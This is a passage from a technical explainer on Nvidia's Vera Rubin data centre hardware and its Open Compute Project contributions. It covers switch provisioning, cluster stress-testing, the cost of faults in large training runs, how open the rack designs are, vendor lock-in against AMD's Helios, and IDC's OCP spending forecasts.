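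Operators may choose another open protocol. Meta has released open source implementations of MetaRoCE, its RDMA transport for AI networks. At @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026), engineers from Meta and AMD presented results from multiplane networks and described plans to release compliance tests. Both ends of a connection must use the same transport, so a buyer should choose the protocol before ordering adapters from several companies.

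### What buyers can order

As of early December 2026, buyers can order Spectrum-6 switches and download FBOSS. Dell also offers the switches under its own brand. Nvidia names CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first users, so smaller customers should ask for a firm delivery date.

| Item | Shared part | Nvidia's part | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-IceCube | FBOSS, SAI and Open Rack | Spectrum-6 chip | Meta is adopting it; others can order Nvidia's own Spectrum-6 switches |
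| USFP | Open specification, still to come | Module format, developed with Cisco | No |
| Falcon | Google's protocol | Future adapters that support it | Protocol yes, Nvidia adapters no |

Competing switches of similar capacity are also on sale. Narcisi reports that Cisco has begun shipping systems based on its G300 chip, and StorageReview's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 Switch Series Unleashing 102.4 Tbps Switching Capacity* covers Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. A builder can therefore get the port counts in the two-tier calculation without Nvidia's chip, but has to check separately that the adapters and software support multiple planes.

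### Configuring the switches

Before the hardware arrives, operators can use DSX Air, a simulation service, to build a virtual copy of the site's computers, network and storage and check it for configuration errors. A simulation can't reveal a dirty fibre or a loose connector, so the physical network still needs testing.

At 20 minutes each, configuring 6,144 switches by hand would take 2,048 hours, about a year of work for one engineer. Nvidia's Config Manager automates it. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with Config Manager* sets out the process:

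1. Engineers enter the switches and their connections in Nautobot, an inventory database.
2. Config Manager combines this information with templates to produce a configuration for each switch.
3. Technicians connect and power on a switch, which requests a network address.
4. The switch downloads its configuration and firmware, and Nautobot marks it "Provisioned" if the process succeeds.

In production, the software needs at least three servers with a total of 96 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The builder has to install these and a small management network before the main network exists.

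Automation can also spread a mistake quickly, because an error in a template may reach every switch of the same type. In a multiplane network, engineers can reduce this risk by changing one plane first while the other seven keep running. The next deployment can also overwrite a corrected inventory entry in Nautobot with outdated data if the original data-loading job is still in the installation file.

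A "provisioned" status also doesn't prove that the cables are connected correctly. If an installer swaps two fibres, both links may work but lead to the wrong planes. Switches can send their identity to their neighbours, so the operator should compare those identities with the inventory before starting performance tests.

### Preparing racks and machines for tenants

The operator then brings the racks to a known state. The firmware in all 27 trays of an NVL72 must be compatible because NVLink spans the whole rack. Rack Management Service treats the rack as one unit for firmware and maintenance, according to 电子产品世界. This reduces the risk of missing a tray during an update.

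Above the firmware, many operators run Kubernetes, an open source system that distributes programs across a group of machines. Nvidia (2026) calls setting it up for Vera Rubin "complex and error-prone", because drivers, operating system kernels, networking and schedulers all have to match. Nvidia's AI Cluster Runtime records a set of software versions as a recipe that operators can apply again after a repair.

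The machines are then ready for tenants. Many AI customers rent *bare metal*, meaning whole machines with no virtualisation layer between their software and the hardware. The tenant controls the main processor, so the operator has to separate customers elsewhere. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA DSX OS*, Nvidia's Infra Controller, or NICo, manages the machines and uses BlueField network processors to isolate tenants.

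In October, Nvidia added a Cluster API Provider, which connects NICo to Kubernetes' standard method for creating clusters. An operator can specify the cluster it wants, and the provider requests suitable machines from NICo. Red Hat has integrated NICo with its own AI platform. Before reusing a machine, an operator should erase its storage and check its firmware, since the previous tenant may have changed either.

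| DSX OS tool | Purpose | Licence | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config Manager | Configures switches | Open source; confirm terms in the repository | Developer preview in October 2026 |
| Rack Management Service | Manages racks and firmware | Open source; confirm terms in the repository | New public release |
| Cluster API Provider | Prepares machines for Kubernetes clusters | Open source; confirm terms in the repository | New public release |
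| Cluster Readiness Engine | Tests the cluster | Apache 2.0 | New public release |

Saturn Cloud says most DSX OS components use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows companies to change the software and sell products based on it. Nvidia developed the four tools from its experience with DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. There is little public record of other companies using them at their sites, and operators should be especially careful about using a preview to configure a production network.

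Nvidia says its software cuts the time needed to turn bare machines into a production cluster from days to hours. 电子产品世界 links the saving to the Cluster API Provider, while IT之家 links it to all four tools. Neither gives the size of the cluster or says whether the time includes testing. Nvidia also claims a reduction from weeks or months to days or hours for DSX Air, and this probably overlaps with the first claim.

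Even if the claim is right, software installation is a small part of opening a large site. If each cable carries four of the eight-plane network's 2.1 million links and takes three minutes to install and check, fifty technicians working eight hours a day would need about 66 working days. Saving two days on software is useful, but late cables or failed tests can easily cause a longer delay.

### Stress-testing the cluster

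Nvidia (2026) warns that a machine can pass basic health checks and show normal utilisation while one of its GPUs slows a whole training job. A GPU may count as busy even when it is running below full speed.

Cluster Readiness Engine tests groups of machines by measuring how quickly GPUs exchange data through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and by running actual training workloads. The operator sets the minimum performance for each test.

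When a group fails, the software divides it in half and tests again until it finds the suspect machine. The 131,072 GPUs in the network example sit in 32,768 compute trays. Because 32,768 is 2¹⁵, finding one faulty tray takes 15 rounds, or two and a half hours at ten minutes a round.

This method works best when the fault stays with one machine. A congestion problem may disappear as the groups get smaller, and two faulty machines can make both halves fail. Engineers then have to repeat the test with different groups or look at the switches between them.

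If the speed of healthy trays follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a threshold of 3% below the average would reject about 44 healthy trays out of 32,768. A looser threshold would reject fewer healthy trays but could accept a slow tray.

| Fault | How it appears | Test that can find it | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating GPU | Lower clock speed, often with normal utilisation | Sustained training workload | Every GPU waits for the slow one |
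| Dirty or damaged fibre | Errors, resent data or a link that drops under load | NCCL test across many machines | Slow exchanges or a crash |
| Fibres in the wrong ports | Working links but uneven traffic | Comparison with the inventory | Congestion in one plane |
| Mismatched drivers or firmware | Failures on some machines only | Version check, then a short training job | The job fails to start, or crashes |
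| GPU that calculates incorrectly | Sometimes no error at all | Comparison with known results | A damaged model or unstable training |

A performance threshold won't catch the last fault in the table, because a GPU can produce wrong answers at full speed. Some faults appear only after weeks of use, so the tests can't "guarantee hardware health before training begins", as Gibson reports Nvidia claiming they do.

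Testing also uses GPU time that the operator could rent out. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a 48-hour test of all 131,072 GPUs takes up time worth $19 million. The operator can reduce this loss by testing each rack as it arrives and running a shorter test of the whole cluster at the end. That last test should ramp up in steps agreed with the utility, because the racks together can draw more than 400 MW.

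### When a fault reaches a training run

If one GPU in a 131,072-GPU training job runs 10% slower than the others and every step waits for it, the whole job runs at 90% of its proper speed. This is like losing about 13,000 GPUs, and at $3 per GPU-hour it wastes almost $1 million a day. Customers may see only that the job is slower than expected.

A crash is easier to notice. Jobs save their progress at intervals and restart from the last save after a crash. If the lost work and the restart together take 20 minutes, a job of this size loses about 44,000 GPU-hours, worth $131,000.

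Large training jobs are likely to crash even on tested hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 131,072 GPUs would stop about every 23 minutes. If it saved its progress only every half hour, it would usually fail before the next save. Newer hardware may be more reliable, but a job of that size still needs frequent saves and spare machines.

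Operators therefore have to keep testing after the site opens. Another open source tool, NVSentinel, monitors for faults and can move work off an unhealthy machine. Cluster Readiness Engine can test the repaired machine before it returns to service. Nvidia also recommends testing after driver updates and expansions, because a certificate from opening day doesn't cover later changes to equipment or software.

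The lease or cloud contract should name the tests, the minimum results and the changes that require a new test. Because Cluster Readiness Engine is open source, a tenant can run the same version with the same thresholds and compare its results with the operator's before it starts paying.

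## How open the designs are and who gains

Nvidia describes all its October contributions as open, but a buyer can do much more with some of them than with others. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Can anyone read the document?
2. Under what licence may a company build from it?
3. Can a second supplier's part replace the first supplier's?
4. Who decides the next version?
5. Does it work with another maker's chips?

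Two designs from 2025 differ in how much choice of supplier they leave the buyer. The Open Compute Project describes Google's Deschutes CDU as an assembly of components from several well-known vendors, with shared instructions for installation and maintenance, so an owner can buy the next unit from another manufacturer. Meta's Clemente tray also has a public specification, but it holds two GB300 boards that only Nvidia sells.

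| | MGX 1.2 | ODCS v0.7 | Grid Resilience Specification | DSX OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read it? | Rack and compute tray designs, through OCP | Yes, through OCP | Yes | Source code of the four October tools |
| Licence | Check the OCP files | Check the OCP files | Matters less, since it describes behaviour | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Second supplier's part? | Frames, busbars and couplings, after testing; not GPU boards or NVLink switches | This is the aim, but no finished hall has tested it | Any equipment that responds as required | Anyone may rewrite the code |
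| Who decides the next version? | Nvidia, in practice | AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia, though others may publish their own versions |
| Other makers' chips? | Ordinary 19-inch servers; other AI chips only through Nvidia's NVLink Fusion | Probably, since AMD is a publisher | Yes | In part; some functions need Nvidia hardware |

The designs become less open the closer they get to the chip. Nvidia loses nothing by sharing the grid requirements, because a voltage dip affects a site the same way whichever GPUs are inside. It has more to lose by sharing the rack design, because the rack's shape and connectors help determine whose processors a customer buys.

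### Licences and labels

IDC's market study *The Market for IT Infrastructure and Technologies Based on Open Compute Project* (2025) attributes part of OCP's growth to designs that any organisation can obtain and use. However, a company allowed to read a drawing may still need permission to manufacture from it, as well as a licence for the patents behind it.

Many OCP specifications carry an agreement drafted by the Open Web Foundation, a non-profit that writes standard licences. The agreement lets anyone copy and adapt the text. The contributor also promises not to enforce patents that a manufacturer must use to follow the specification. This promise covers only technology that the document describes in detail, not technology it merely mentions. A factory might be free to build the rack but still need permission to copy a connector that the drawings identify only by name.

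SemiAnalysis lists Paladin HD2 connectors for both the links between boards and the NVLink connections in the Vera Rubin trays. Paladin is a brand of the American manufacturer Amphenol, so a competitor would probably need Amphenol's permission or its own design that fits the same socket.

Neither Mitchell nor Gibson names the licence for MGX 1.2 or the two co-published specifications, so a manufacturer should look for it in the OCP files before paying for tooling. Most of DSX OS is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is easier to assess because it covers both the code and its contributors' patents.

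Products marked *OCP Accepted* come with public design files, while makers of *OCP Inspired* products follow an accepted specification but may keep their own files private. A buyer who wants a second factory to be able to copy a part is better off with an *OCP Accepted* product.

### Who decides the next version

OCP's Cliff Grossner told Futuriom that the organisation is a forum for building consensus before formal standards exist. But by October, factories were already making the Vera Rubin rack, so there was little left to agree on. A competitor who wanted a different busbar would have been asking Nvidia to change the rack mid-production. OCP's reviewers can reject a document, but they can't control what Nvidia builds next.

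Control of the ODCS is more widely shared, because four companies publish it and two of them sell competing GPUs. None of the four is a colocation provider or equipment maker, although such companies will build many of the halls and most of the plant. They can comment through OCP's project groups. A provider that needs a particular pipe size or floor load in version 1.0 should comment before the publishers settle the dimensions.

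Nvidia accepts shared control in some areas. It says it helped found OCP's Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), the common command set for switch chips, and sits on its governing board. Customers such as Meta buy switch chips from several companies and want the same software to run on all of them, so a supplier that refused to take part could lose orders. Nvidia faces less of this pressure over its GPUs.

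### What Nvidia keeps

Nvidia contributed the designs of the frame and the compute tray, including connector positions and the routes for power and coolant. As in 2024, it kept its chip designs, including those of its GPUs, CPUs, network processors and NVLink switches. It also controls CUDA, the programming system that much GPU software depends on.

NVLink is the hardest of these to replace. Each Rubin GPU can send about 1.8 terabytes per second to the other GPUs in its rack over NVLink, but only 0.2 terabytes per second over the network between racks. Engineers write training and inference software to use NVLink wherever possible, so a GPU without access to it would delay the other 71 in the rack.

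Another company could use the public drawings to build a tray that slides into an MGX rack, receives 50 volts and connects to the coolant. But the data connectors at the back lead to NVLink switches, which can't exchange data with a GPU that lacks NVLink.

### How an open rack can tie a buyer to one chip maker

Suppose that the owner of a hall full of Vera Rubin racks wants to replace them with AMD's.

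| Item | Can the owner keep it? |
|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | Yes, if the total load is similar |
| CDUs and main pipes | Usually, if flow and temperature suit the new racks |
| Row layout and pipe branches | Only if the hall allows for both rack widths |
| Frames, busbars and rack manifolds | No, because AMD's rack has a different frame |
| Compute trays, switch trays and NVLink cables | No |
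| Software written for CUDA | Only after engineers adapt and test it |

An owner who replaces the GPUs also has to replace the system around them, which means almost everything inside the racks, but can keep most of the building. The public rack design gave the owner a choice of suppliers for the frame and the busbar, but these are a small part of the price.

The Vera CPU rack shares spare parts and a flexible floor plan with the NVL72. This convenience mainly helps operators that stay with Nvidia's racks, which gives them another reason to stay.

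CPU racks are nevertheless the easiest racks to buy from another supplier, because much of the work AI agents need from them can run on any modern server processor. Martin reports that Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro showed racks that each hold more than 46,000 Intel cores and draw about 133 kW. A full Vera CPU rack has 22,528 cores. The counts don't show which rack is faster, since Intel uses small, efficient cores, but a buyer can test both on its own programs.

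*NVLink Fusion* is Nvidia's offer to companies that design their own chips. Nvidia says it opens its NVLink infrastructure platform to "third-party XPUs", meaning other companies' AI processors. Amazon said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support Fusion. A cloud company can use its own chip in place of Nvidia's GPU and still use Nvidia's rack, cables and switches. But it has to build NVLink technology into its chip and buy Nvidia's switches, so it depends on Nvidia for the interconnect instead of the GPU. Few companies can afford to design a chip, and Fusion does not help a customer who just wants to put an AMD GPU in an MGX rack.

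### Open Rack Wide and the open interconnects

The rival open approach starts with Open Rack Wide, Meta's double-width frame. Hanselman and Liu (2025) said on S&P Global's podcast *Next in Tech* that the extra width is meant to increase density and make servicing easier. A wide tray can hold components side by side that a narrow tray has to stack or squeeze together.

Open Rack Wide does better than MGX on two of the five questions. Its sponsor, Meta, buys AI chips from several companies, so it has less reason to favour one of them in the next version. The frame also doesn't depend on a particular link between GPUs, so another chipmaker could design trays for it, as AMD did with Helios, which holds 72 GPUs, as many as the NVL72.

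AMD supplies all 72 GPUs in a Helios rack, so a buyer can't mix in GPUs from other companies. Helios differs from Nvidia's rack mainly in the links between GPUs, which use UALink, an open specification from a consortium whose members include AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Version 1.0, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 processors in one group. AMD sends UALink traffic over Ethernet, so another company can supply the switches, using chips from an independent supplier such as Broadcom.

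| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | MGX | Open Rack Wide |
| GPUs | Nvidia | AMD |
| Links between GPUs | NVLink | UALink over Ethernet |
| Switch chips | Nvidia | Broadcom and potentially others |
| Main GPU software | CUDA, proprietary | ROCm, mostly open source |

The Open Compute Project (OCP) has its own effort to adapt Ethernet to the links inside a rack, called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were members when it began in October 2025. In April 2026, OCP approved contributions that included a document of network operators' requirements, from which chipmakers can learn what buyers want. Compatible chips and switches normally take years to follow. Even then, sharing a switch would not be enough for two companies' GPUs to work closely on one model. They would also need the same rules for reading each other's memory,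 and software that supports both.

Buyers with smaller models have a simpler option. Intel's forthcoming D-series GPU, designed for inference, is a card for PCIe, the standard slot in most servers. Martin reports that it draws up to 350 watts, needs only air cooling, and fits eight to a server. A rival Nvidia card of up to 600 watts uses the same kind of slot, so the owner of a suitable server could change GPU makers without changing the rack. Communication between the cards is much slower, however, which rules them out for the largest training jobs.

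Nvidia and AMD can both use OCP's coolant couplings, CDU designs and methods for connecting computers to building controls, and both published the ODCS. A builder can therefore order the grid connection, main pipes and much of the cooling plant before choosing between Nvidia and AMD. The builder has to choose when fixing the rack spacing and the pipe branches that serve the racks. After that, the tenant's software usually matters more than the frame, since a company with years of work in CUDA has a strong reason to stay with Nvidia.

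### What IDC's $800 billion forecast measures

OCP regularly forecasts spending on equipment that follows its specifications. The latest forecast is about $800 billion in 2029 and $892 billion in 2030, from a study the OCP Foundation commissioned from IDC, according to ServerNews' *IDC* (2026). The 2030 figure would be about 51% of the market IDC studied.

Earlier forecasts were far too low. Open Compute Project's *OCP Adoption* (2024) reports the results of the first two studies below, and *OCP Adoption* (2025) reports those of the third.

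| Study | Spending in 2025 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2022 | | $36 billion in 2026 |
| IDC, January 2024 | | $56 billion in 2026, $73.5 billion in 2028 |
| IDC, December 2025 | $132 billion | $295 billion in 2029 |
| IDC, October 2026 | $154 billion | About $800 billion in 2029 |

Spending in 2025 was already double IDC's January 2024 forecast for 2028. IDC raised its estimate for 2025 by 17% between its last two studies, so even the starting figure is uncertain.

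The total covers equipment that buyers anywhere, OCP members or not, purchase "based on OCP-recognized specifications". 林 (2026), in *IDCがOCP関連予測を2.7倍の8000億ドルへ上方修正、チップから電力網まで広がる共同設計の仕組み*, attributes much of the growth to use by non-members. Servers account for $814 billion of the 2030 figure, or 91%, and AI equipment for about $628 billion. Server prices include processors, so if the study counts racks such as the GB200 NVL72, most of the money spent on those "open" systems pays for proprietary chips.

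GlobeNewswire's *OCP (Open Compute Project) Rack Market Forecast Report 2025-2026 & 2030* (2026) forecasts that sales of OCP racks alone will grow from $1.68 billion in 2025 to $4.32 billion in 2030, about 0.5% of IDC's total for that year. Differences in definition can't fully explain so large a gap between the two forecasts. The smaller forecast is the better planning figure for a manufacturer of frames.

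The sharp revision partly reflects a bigger market. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) put all spending on AI servers and storage at $758 billion in 2029, and in July IDC (2026) raised this to $1.08 trillion. That forecast grew by a factor of 1.4, while the OCP forecast grew by a factor of 2.7. Dell'Oro has nearly doubled its forecast for all data centre investment in 2030 since January, partly because of higher commodity costs, DataCenterNews reports. Market growth therefore leaves a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 unexplained, depending on which comparison is fairer. OCP designs must be taking a larger share, or IDC must be counting more products as OCP designs.

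Sales of rack-scale systems are a likely explanation. 金融界's *IDC：2026年AI基建支出料增长56%至4970亿美元 Arm架构取代x86成主流算力平台* (2026) reports IDC's quarterly figures for servers with AI accelerators. Those with Arm-based CPUs, which include Nvidia's Blackwell racks, rose from $29.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $53 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those with x86 CPUs, the type that Intel and AMD make, fell from $51.9 billion to $34.6 billion. The Arm share rose from 36% to 61% in two quarters. Because Nvidia contributed the GB200 rack to OCP in 2024, this kind of shift could raise the OCP total considerably even if buyers had no interest in open designs.

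### Nvidia's argument and the analysts' reading

DeLaere told Dotson that Nvidia shares its designs because the industry can't manufacture and deploy AI factories fast enough. The growth of the supply chain supports part of this explanation. In October 2025, Nvidia counted more than 50 partners preparing for its new MGX servers. A year later it counted more than 200 using MGX designs, though the two counts may define a partner differently. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that hundreds of suppliers are working on Vera Rubin, 150 of them in Taiwan, with over 350 factories in 30 countries.

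But these companies joined before Nvidia gave the Vera Rubin designs to OCP, so their number is evidence for the benefits of sharing a design with partners, not of publishing it. As of early December, it is too soon to tell how many companies outside Nvidia's programme have started production. Shared designs also do little to shorten the wait for a grid connection.

张 reports that unnamed analysts see another motive, which is to establish Nvidia's designs as the default while the industry's standards are still forming. Demand is spreading from GPUs to CPUs and network equipment, and the company whose specification becomes the benchmark gains an advantage in both. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes a related expansion into power systems and finance, including a $500 billion capital initiative. Lenders would find a standard rack easier to value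 and resell, which gives Nvidia another reason to want one.

Nvidia's earlier contributions fit this reading fairly well. Nvidia says that its HGX H100 baseboard, a circuit board for eight GPUs, became the "de facto baseboard standard for AI servers" after it shared the design through OCP. Customers could choose among many server makers, but every board carried Nvidia GPUs. Server makers had already used earlier HGX boards for years, so sharing the design probably reinforced an existing default more than it created one.

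OCP's network card format, NIC 3.0, gives buyers a choice of chipmaker that the OCP baseboard does not. Broadcom, Intel and Nvidia all make cards for the same slot, so an owner can replace one company's card with another's. Nvidia's ConnectX-7 is one of the contributed designs.

Nvidia's argument and the analysts' reading are compatible. Cheaper and more plentiful racks, pumps and halls let customers install more GPUs, which earn Nvidia most of its money. Nvidia can want faster construction and also prefer that everyone builds around its own rack. Its work with AMD on the ODCS and ESUN would be harder to explain if its only aim were to exclude competitors.

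### Equipment makers, colocation providers and AMD

Equipment makers, including the Taiwanese companies that DIGITIMES expects to benefit, can reach more customers but face more competitors. SemiAnalysis values the Rubin build-out at $500 billion and argues that each supplier's share of the parts will decide who wins and loses. A part accounting for 1% of that total would be worth $5 billion. A newcomer can use a public drawing to compete for some of those orders, so established makers may have to cut their prices.

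Access to the public designs doesn't guarantee that a supplier will make sales, though. In September, LG Electronics obtained Nvidia's certification for its liquid cooling equipment, which 张's outlet described in a headline as admission to AI data centre projects. Nvidia thus still influences which products buyers trust, as it does through DSX Ready. Established suppliers with approved products and test records may keep much of their advantage. The research firm MarketsandMarkets also lists interoperability problems at multi-vendor OCP sites among the market's main challenges.

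林 argues that open specifications reduce the risk of shortages and price rises that comes with depending on one vendor. This is true for a pump or a busbar if several factories make compatible versions. But when GPUs are scarce, the owner of an MGX rack can still buy them from only one vendor.

The ODCS matters more to colocation providers than the rack design does, because they own the building and their tenants usually own the racks. They gain if a hall can serve a second tenant without a major refit, though there is no evidence of that saving yet.

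AMD has perhaps the clearest reason to support a common building design. Martin notes that Nvidia has far more AI infrastructure revenue than AMD. If builders designed their halls only for Nvidia's racks, AMD would have to persuade each customer to pay for a refit as well as for new racks. A hall that accepts both companies' racks lets AMD compete whenever a tenant replaces its hardware.

The builder pays for that flexibility. ServerNews reports that Meta is preparing five-tonne racks with AMD chips. Two GB200 racks side by side weigh about 2.7 tonnes, so a floor for the AMD racks needs to be much stronger. AMD will benefit only if the ODCS makes allowances like this mandatory, or if enough builders choose to pay for them.

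Large buyers such as Meta may gain most. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) supports common standards that still leave room for companies to differ. Meta can credibly threaten to move an order from Nvidia to AMD because its halls suit more than one chipmaker's hardware and its engineers can adapt its software. A small cloud company with one hall and customers who ask for Nvidia's CUDA software has access to the same published designs but has much less bargaining power.
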